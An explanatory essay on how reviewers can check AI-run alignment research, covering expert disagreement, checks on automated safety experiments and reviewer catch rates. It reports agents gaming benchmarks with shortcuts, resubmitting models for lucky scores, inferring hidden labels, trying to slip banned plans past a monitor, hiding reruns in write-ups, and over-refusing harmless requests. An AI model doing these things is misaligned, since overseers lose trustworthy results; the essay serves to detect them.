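If human judgement is to be the standard, experts should at least agree with one another. In *TASTE*, a project run through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether they do when judging proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question asked what research would help when a defence does well in tests but new attacks still get through in real use.

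Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

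Before any discussion, agreement was 53%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68% in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence afterwards, but was 42% at medium confidence and 46% at weak confidence.

To build a benchmark from these judgements, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Many of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so often no second researcher had scored both, and the estimate may compare scores from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored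 both proposals.

The 77% figure applies to clear cases, which Baig and colleagues selected because the judge was sure and the gap was wide. The figure of about 50% is a better guide to a typical pair of proposals. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and sometimes judged topics outside their speciality. More time and more relevant expertise might raise agreement considerably.

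Transcripts of the discussions suggest how much more time could help. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will carry over to new settings | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
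| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which careful reading, clearer writing and better background knowledge could resolve. Another 44% come from different expectations and priorities, which would remain even if reviewers were more attentive.

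Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Suppose that each pair of proposals has a right answer, that two researchers are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability *a*, the probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is *a*² + (1 − *a*)². This equals 77% when *a* is about 87% or about 13%, so we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the researchers are usually right or usually wrong. On most subjects, we can dismiss the second possibility because experts' answers have so often proved right, but alignment researchers have few such confirmations for their forecasts about future AI.

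Experts seem to agree more when they judge single arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects objections to positions in philosophy, AI safety and other fields, and rates each one for qualities such as centrality and strength. They reason that people who disagree about a conclusion can still recognise a good objection to it. In one example, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critic replies that the first fact already contains an "ought". All three experts rated this reply almost worthless because the first fact only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1.

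Dividing a safety argument into separate steps may therefore make it easier to judge. But most of the ratings come from one researcher, and the people who checked them worked on the same project. Someone still has to decide what all the arguments show together.

### Whether success on easier problems carries over

AI systems could earn trust by solving problems whose answers people can check. An agent that has solved hard problems in mathematics can clearly produce more than slop, and its developers might reasonably expect it to do good work on alignment too.

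Evidence from current models suggests that this carries over only in part. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they do significantly worse on challenges that require strategic judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight numerically scored AI research problems and let them decide which experiments to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On the TASTE pairs, by contrast, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the other models did no better than chance.

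The gap between the two studies is hard to interpret. Jaffe and Sherburn scored models against experimental results, while Baig and colleagues scored them against human preferences, which are uncertain. The human researchers, unlike the models, had also discussed the proposals. When a reader raised this in the online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions. On pairs written for the same question, it seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question.

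Other results suggest that a model can do well on one task that lacks a clear answer and poorly on another. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper and colleagues combined their ratings of arguments with tests of consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index, with 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91, but it was near chance on TASTE. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, so general progress does help with conceptual reasoning. The kind of training may matter too. In their 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues found that letting models from that year reason at length before answering made little difference to how well they judged arguments. Their best guess was that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it did not transfer. Newer models may differ, since Fable 5's score on TASTE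 rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

Success on checkable problems is a good sign for alignment research when both require the same skill. An agent that reliably finds bugs in ordinary training code, for example, will probably find them in the code for an honesty test. But Bowkis and colleagues describe a case where the skills differ. A developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent may become excellent at this, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it will have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

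It also matters whether anyone has tested how an AI trained on easier work performs on harder work. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on the easiest physics problems and testing it on the next level of difficulty, as evidence of how it would do on a third level that people cannot check. This works only if the step from the second level to the third resembles the step from the first to the second. Problems that are just longer or more intricate are a poor substitute for problems on which human judgement is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues propose two better substitutes: questions that a specialist can answer but the supervisor cannot, and research problems solved after the agent's training data ends. In both cases, someone knows the answer and can check whether the agent was right or only persuasive.

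Training on the harder work can also undo what the agent learned on the easier work. In mathematics, only a correct proof earns a reward. If the developer then trains the same agent on human ratings of its safety arguments, it may learn to be rigorous in mathematics but agreeable in its safety arguments. Before relying on an agent's record in mathematics, a developer should therefore know how the agent was rewarded for its alignment work.

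### Whether science would correct the mistake

Later work corrected the belief in the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works much better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Correction also takes time, so at any given moment most of what a field believes could be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

In alignment research, a developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake in its safety case. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where a mistake spoils a training run and the researchers try again.

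This argument applies to some claims much more than others. If an agent wrongly reports that a current model cheats less on coding tasks, users will probably discover the mistake within weeks, before it does much harm. If it wrongly reports that the next model would not seize an opportunity to do serious harm, testing the claim directly means giving the model that opportunity. Many claims fall in between. A developer can study a new model in confinement before giving it wide access, and may discover a wrong prediction while there is still time to act.

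Evidence can still be useful when nobody can run the final test. Carlsmith remarks that he can be quite sure an acquaintance would not stab him, even if he has never handed the man a knife. His confidence rests on long experience of people, including what they do when they are holding knives. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than themselves. Until someone does, developers can allow time for correction by delaying full deployment after a favourable assessment and having other researchers use that time to try to prove the assessment wrong.

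### Sorting results by what can settle them

A study usually contains several kinds of claims, so a reviewer should classify each claim rather than the whole study. Suppose an agent invents a training method that cuts a model's deceptive answers from 12% to 3%, and recommends the method for the next, more capable model.

| What can settle the claim | Example | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
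| A test | Deceptive answers fell from 12% to 3% | Repeat the measurement with fresh questions |
| An expert | The comparison with the older method was fair | Ask specialists to judge separately, before they see the agent's conclusion |
| Nothing yet, because experts disagree | The method will keep the next model honest | Report the range of opinion and look for an experiment that would narrow it |

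A claim belongs in the top row if, before the decision, someone can safely run a test that would probably come out differently if the claim were false. The test must also match the claim. Repeating a measurement can confirm that the score fell, but not that the questions measure honesty.

Before a claim goes in the middle row, several experts should judge it independently, and they should have a record of being right on similar questions that were later settled. One expert's confidence is not enough. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed with people of similar experience, and nobody would have known if only one of them had judged each proposal. Specialists can point to a record of judging whether a comparison was fair, since many unfair comparisons have come to light when others repeated them. If experts all agree about a future model but have no such record, the claim is safer in the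 bottom row.

Discussion can show where a disputed claim belongs. If two experts disagree because one misread the method, discussion will soon resolve it, and the claim moves to the middle row. If they disagree because only one expects the method to work on larger models, more discussion may not help, but an experiment on a somewhat larger model might. Claims do move up this way. Carlsmith notes that ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical have become partly testable as models have improved.

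The developer in the example needs the bottom claim to be true because it wants to use the method on the next model. Even if reviewers confirmed beyond doubt that the fall from 12% to 3% was real and the comparison was fair, the recommendation would still depend on a prediction that experts dispute.

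## Checking a single AI-run safety experiment

A reviewer can check whether a training method made a current model more honest, though she cannot yet determine whether it will keep a future model honest. Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 show how to do such a check. The researchers described many ways their agents' results could mislead, and several of the checks below come from their reports.

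### The April experiment: a weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that resembles humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small language model, the teacher, labels examples, often incorrectly. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The agents had to find training methods that would make the student as accurate as if it had learned from correct labels.

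The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise.

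### The August experiment: ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Altogether the agents produced 1,601 methods.

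A method's score on each benchmark is its improvement over the untrained model, divided by the improvement a perfect result would give. The overall score is the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that fails to improve on just one benchmark gets zero overall.

The researchers also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. As a further test, the researchers ran selected methods through Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and another grades the responses. These methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

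Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing its score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

### Precautions before the results come in

A reviewer's job is easier if the agent has committed to a plan. In the August experiment, each agent had to write a short paper before training, setting out its method, data and reasons for expecting the method to work. The system locked this text and later published it beside the score, so an agent could not make up a reason for its method's success afterwards.

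Agents seem to need locked plans. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the agents' work. One grader, David Africa, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". A locked plan would have shown which choices the agent made before it saw any data. But an agent can still lock 150 plans and report only the best. Chen and colleagues did not run their experiment without the locked papers, so we can't tell how many mistakes the locking prevented.

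The second precaution is to compare the code with the write-up. In August, an AI monitor did this before each training run. It rejected a method if the code differed materially from the paper or the paper left out details needed to repeat the work. Any later change to the code cancelled the approval. Chen and colleagues did not test this check separately either. When they scanned the agents' full working afterwards, they found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, including eight attempts to get a banned plan past the reviewing monitor. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents, as this one did, may also share their blind spots.

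Some outside evidence supports looking beyond the finished paper. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories examined 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying only on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reviews papers. The tool was also the most lenient reviewer available to the two agents Kirgis and colleagues studied. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though their other reviews were much more negative.

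Testing on data hidden from the agents is the check with the best evidence. Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents on prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions planted in the text it is processing, and scored the team on a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not worked on, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the gain carried over to others. A reviewer who saw only the scores the agents were trying to raise would have approved methods that fixed very little.

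An agent can also learn hidden labels without opening the file that contains them. In April, the agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. For the five examples they were least sure of, agents changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out which answer was right. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. An agent can learn something about the test from every score, so the reviewer should keep back some data on which the agent never receives a score.

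As a last precaution, the reviewer can write down what result she expects, and why, before she reads the conclusion. The radiologists who rated mammograms saw the machine's suggestion before they had formed a view, whereas a reviewer who writes a prediction forms hers first. Suppose she reads about a training method and predicts that deceptive answers will fall from 12% to 8%. If the agent reports 3%, she has a reason to look for a shortcut. If it reports 8%, she should still do the ordinary checks, since she and the agent may have made the same mistake.

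Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions of this kind from twelve of their coauthors. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but the agents solved every technical problem except one software bug. The written predictions made these misjudgements visible, but nobody has tested whether writing predictions down makes reviewers more accurate.

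### The order of the checks

Once the results are in, the reviewer can work through the following checks. Reading the method comes first because it takes little effort, and if the method contains a serious shortcut, the other checks are unnecessary.

| How the result can mislead | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| The score comes from a shortcut | Reads the method, then tests it on new data |
| The winner had a lucky score | Retrains it and scores it on data that played no part in choosing it |
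| A test for harm was too weak to find any | Works out the smallest harm the test could have detected |
| One side of a comparison had an advantage | Compares equal numbers of attempts, and best with best |
| The method works only where the agent developed it | Tries another model |
| The write-up claims more than the results support | Compares it with a record of every run |

### Shortcuts

In April, some agents found high-scoring methods that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. One of the extra tasks was to judge whether answers to math problems were correct. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. In a coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked.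 Agents also learned to group programs by the AI model that had written them, because some groups contained more correct programs than others. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries and used only the chat task for their main result.

New test data would not necessarily have exposed the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues set aside mathematics and coding questions that differed from the training questions, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. Presumably the most common answer is often right for the same reason in different collections of mathematics problems.

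The reviewer reads the method before she runs anything, to find out what information produces the score and whether it would be available in the situation the experiment represents. For example, humans supervising a more capable AI will not always have a set of answers in which the most common one is right. She can also replace the teacher's labels with random ones and repeat the training. If the score stays high, the improvement comes from something other than the teacher's labels, perhaps the student's own knowledge, which the experiment allowed it to use, or a pattern in the data.

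Reading the methods is still practical. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

Other shortcuts become obvious once somebody measures the right side effect. A model that refuses everything will never help with a harmful request, so in the jailbreak runs Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models still answered harmless ones. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the safety gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

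### Lucky winners

Every score depends partly on luck. A model that answers 200 test questions would do slightly better or worse on another 200, and training it again with a different random starting point would produce a slightly different model. When an agent tries many methods and reports the one with the highest score, it tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good.

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 8 points too high on average, because the largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The exaggeration is smaller if some methods really are better than others, because which method wins then depends less on chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' winning scores, each the best of roughly 150,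 are biased upwards for this reason.

Agents can also exploit lucky scores deliberately. Of the 39 cheating cases in August, 26 were agents resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score, and one of those reached the top three of its leaderboard. In April, some agents tried many random starting points, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. The same check works whether or not the agent meant to exploit luck. The reviewer retrains the winning method several times from new starting points, scores each model on fresh questions and reports the average.

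It is easy to lose track of which data has already been used to select a method. To pick one for their tests with Petri and on larger models, Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. Because they used that benchmark to choose, the chosen method's score on it may also be too high. They point this out and treat Petri, which played no part in the choice, as the real test.

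In a smaller trial, the same audit provided both the agent's feedback and its final score. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, testing over 50 solutions against a Petri audit. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap on that audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the agent had optimised for the audit, the 65% may overstate how close it came to the released model. A different audit, on which the agent had never received a score, would give a better comparison.

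Even an honestly produced ranking can be less informative at the top than it looks. For two of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard using Petri, which grades behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. The benchmarks may have stopped tracking wider behaviour once a method was reasonably good, or such small models may have had little room left to improve. Either way, a reviewer has no reason to prefer the winner if a simpler mid-ranked method does as well.

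### Tests that could not have found the harm

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows detailed instructions. They gave each score a 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values given the size of the test. A method failed only if the trained model's interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

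All ten reported methods passed this check, but instruction-following fell on all of them, and on five it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. The researchers explain that, with tests of this size, the rule passes almost any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

The rule is forgiving enough to pass a method even when the model's score drops by 10 points. If the untrained model follows 150 of the 200 prompts correctly, it scores 75%, with an interval from about 69% to 81%. If the trained model follows 130 correctly, it scores 65%, with an interval from about 58% to 72%. The method passes because the two intervals overlap.

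The reviewer can get a clearer answer from the same data. Both models answered the same prompts, so she can count the prompts that only one of them got right. Suppose 30 prompts went from right to wrong after training and 10 went from wrong to right. If training made no difference overall, those 40 changes should split about evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about once in 400 tries, so the drop is almost certainly real.

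She can also look at all ten results together. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The scores are not fully independent, since the ten failures involved only five starting models, but it would still be surprising for all ten to fall by chance.

Before accepting a test's finding of no harm, a reviewer should ask how large a harm the test could have missed. This matters even more for reports that a model did not misbehave. If a model behaves deceptively in 2% of the situations an agent might test, an agent that tries 50 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no deception.

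A search can be limited by the measures it tries as well as by the number of cases it covers. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied was looking inside a model for a signal that new data differed from the model's training data. It tried a handful of hand-designed measures, found nothing useful and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent could fairly have concluded only that those particular measures did not work.

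### Unequal comparisons

A comparison can mislead even when every number in it is correct. In Anthropic's summary of the August experiment, one chart shows agents closing 85% of the safety gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages ideas from six people. Elsewhere, the summary compares the best from each side, and the agents' method performed 20% better than the leading human proposal, a much smaller lead than the chart suggests.

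The agents also had about 150 attempts at each failure and could see a score and change their method after each one, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. On the four failures where at least one human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best one, which at their usual pace probably meant trying a few dozen methods. On the other three failures, no human idea did both. A researcher who had seen why her idea failed might have been able to fix it.

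The April comparison has a similar imbalance. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in about 112 hours, compared with 800 for the agents. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the humans tuned existing ones.

Whether this matters depends on the question. A reviewer asking whether agents have better ideas than people would want both to have equal numbers of attempts and equal feedback. A developer deciding how to spend its budget may be content with an unequal comparison, because a large number of attempts is part of what the agents offer. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. They read their result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for humans to refine, not as a direct comparison.

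### Trying another model

A method may depend on some peculiarity of the model or data it came from. After the April experiment, Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods for judging chat replies on mathematics and coding. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

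The second method relied heavily on what the student could do without training, and the student was much weaker at coding than at mathematics. A reviewer who understands why a method works can therefore guess where it is most likely to fail and test it there. She learns more from this than from trying a model that resembles the original.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was a harder test. The method relies on the model having clear preferences between pairs of replies, and on Anthropic's production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw the preferences out properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. One failed attempt does not rule the method out, but it gives no support for using it on a production model.

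The August methods transferred better. The selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used, though these were still small by the standards of leading developers. The hidden benchmarks also tested the same form of each failure as the visible ones. For deception, this was lying under pressure, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from lying on instruction. A reviewer who accepts that a method reduces lying under pressure on several models would still need a separate test for lying on instruction.

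### Write-ups that claim too much

The final check is to compare the write-up with what happened. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Neither came close. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for slower training and excluded improvements that did not count. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

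The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Sol did not mention these reruns, and Fable 5 mentioned them only briefly and only for some measurements. Both described their mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer could have checked every sentence and still been misled.

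The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, so this was probably not an honest error, though Owen and Bye leave open how far it was intentional. A record of every run would have exposed the reruns either way. The system that runs the experiments should keep this record, so that the reviewer can see how many attempts the agent made to get the reported score without relying on it to remember or report its failures. To judge whether the supposed innovation matters, she can remove it and see whether the score falls.

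Humans overstate results too. Chen and colleagues published the August study both as a blog post and as a paper, and the wording differs:

| Subject | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* | *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* |
| Effect on capabilities, in the conclusion | "preserving" | "largely preserving" |
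| What the human researchers developed | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" |

The paper's wording is narrower in every row and fits the evidence better. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the experiment could not show that agents can deal with a failure nobody has learned to measure. The appendix to Chen and colleagues' blog post reports the same falls in instruction-following as the paper, so the post already contained the evidence for "largely". Anthropic's summary is the least cautious, stating that the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

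A summary can also make a result look worse than it was. Anthropic's summary of the April study describes the agents' "most effective" method as bringing no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4. In the full report, that method scored 0.78 on the original task, while the best method scored 0.97. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the 0.97 method had failed in production, but neither the summary nor the full report mentions a production trial of it. A reviewer should trace each important claim, including claims about disappointing results, back to the experiment behind it.

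A claim can carry many caveats and still be unsound. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, and found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented data. But when AI reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents tended to keep the design and add qualifications. The reviewers had raised many of the faults that human graders later found most serious, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. The graders scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and Africa complained that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done. This evidence covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. However, a repeat of one project with a different model produced similar failures.

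A reviewer can judge how much a caveat matters by asking how much of the conclusion would still hold if the caveat were true. Suppose an agent reports that training made a model more honest, and adds that the test questions may not measure honesty. If they don't, the experiment shows nothing about honesty, and the agent needs a better test before anyone approves the result.

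## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers who skim find fewer errors, which makes an agent look more accurate than it is. A record of approvals is therefore weak evidence of the agent's accuracy until someone estimates what share of errors the reviewers catch.

One common way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to put known errors into the work and count how many they find. The other is to have two people review the same work separately and compare their findings.

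### Planted errors

Someone outside the review team puts 20 mistakes into a batch of results and keeps a list of them. If the reviewers find 8, their catch rate is about 40%. Twenty is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 64%. If they found 40 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 50%.

The catch rate also gives a rough idea of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers found 12 errors that nobody had planted, and they catch 40%, the work contained about 30 real errors, of which about 18 remain. The two ends of the interval give totals of about 19 and 63.

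Using planted errors to estimate the catch rate assumes that they are as easy to find as real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If half of the planted errors are obvious and half are subtle, the measured catch rate will be 50%. But if 80% of the agent's errors are subtle, reviewers will catch only 26% of the agent's errors overall. An agent's errors may well be mostly subtle, because training on human approval tends to remove the ones that people notice. A separate catch rate for each kind of error is therefore more informative than one average.

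### Two independent reviewers

The second method comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. Her 10 errors are then about half of the total, which is therefore about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, leaving about 4 that neither found. With numbers this small, the total could also plausibly be as high as about 25.

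This method measures the errors that agents really make, and nobody has to invent any. But it assumes that the reviewers work independently, that one reviewer's success with an error doesn't make the other's more likely, and that every finding is a real error. The estimate goes wrong in different directions when these assumptions fail:

| What goes wrong | Estimated number of errors |
|---|---|
| Some errors are hard for everyone | Too low |
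| The reviewers compare notes before they report | Too low |
| The reviewers look for different kinds of error | Too high |
| Some findings are false alarms | Usually too high |
| Nobody notices that two comments describe the same error | Too high |

The estimate fails most dangerously when some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose the work contains 20 more errors that neither reviewer could recognise. The reviewers would still find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, so the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 40, and they would have missed 24 errors instead of 4.

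AI reviewers miss errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A more varied group can do better. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak knows about the remaining seven only because he planted them. All seven were omissions, where he had deleted something the paper needed, such as a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

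Planted errors can also test whether two reviewers are independent. If each finds half of the planted errors and their misses are unrelated, about a quarter of the errors should escape both reviewers. If 40% escape both, the reviewers share blind spots, and an estimate of the total number of errors based on how many they both found will probably be too low for real errors too.

### What journal reviewers missed

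Medical journals have run some of the largest tests of human experts. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody spotted more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

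*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers sent each reviewer three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

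These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed. An editor wants to know whether to publish a paper, so a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. But this doesn't explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported even fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, the flaw that reviewers caught most often.

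*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the trial, compared reviewers who had attended a workshop or studied a training package with a control group. After training, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for the control group. Six months later, there was no longer any evidence of a benefit. The trained reviewers had not spent more time on the papers, but they had become more likely to recommend rejection.

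*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 trials, likewise found little evidence that training or checklists improve reviewers' reports. Adding a reviewer with statistical expertise did improve the final papers in two trials, but both took place at the same journal. Narrower tools have some support. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online checklist tool were better than the journals' usual process at spotting inadequate reporting in clinical trials. A checklist of what a paper should contain might be especially useful for catching omissions, since a reviewer with only the text has no reminder of what is missing.

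The journal experiments probably give a fair idea of how well an expert catches errors in an unfamiliar paper with limited time. They are a weaker guide to how well alignment researchers catch them, because these researchers may know a project well and can often rerun the code.

### Tests on AI-written code and research

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who used a coding agent for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automated checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix the defect and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

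The researchers also traced how far people got in each task:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the automated checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, one of them by reading and editing the code directly. The most common failure was to do some checking but not check anything relevant. Many people reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own work. A log showing that a reviewer ran tests is therefore weak evidence of her catch rate. Success also varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

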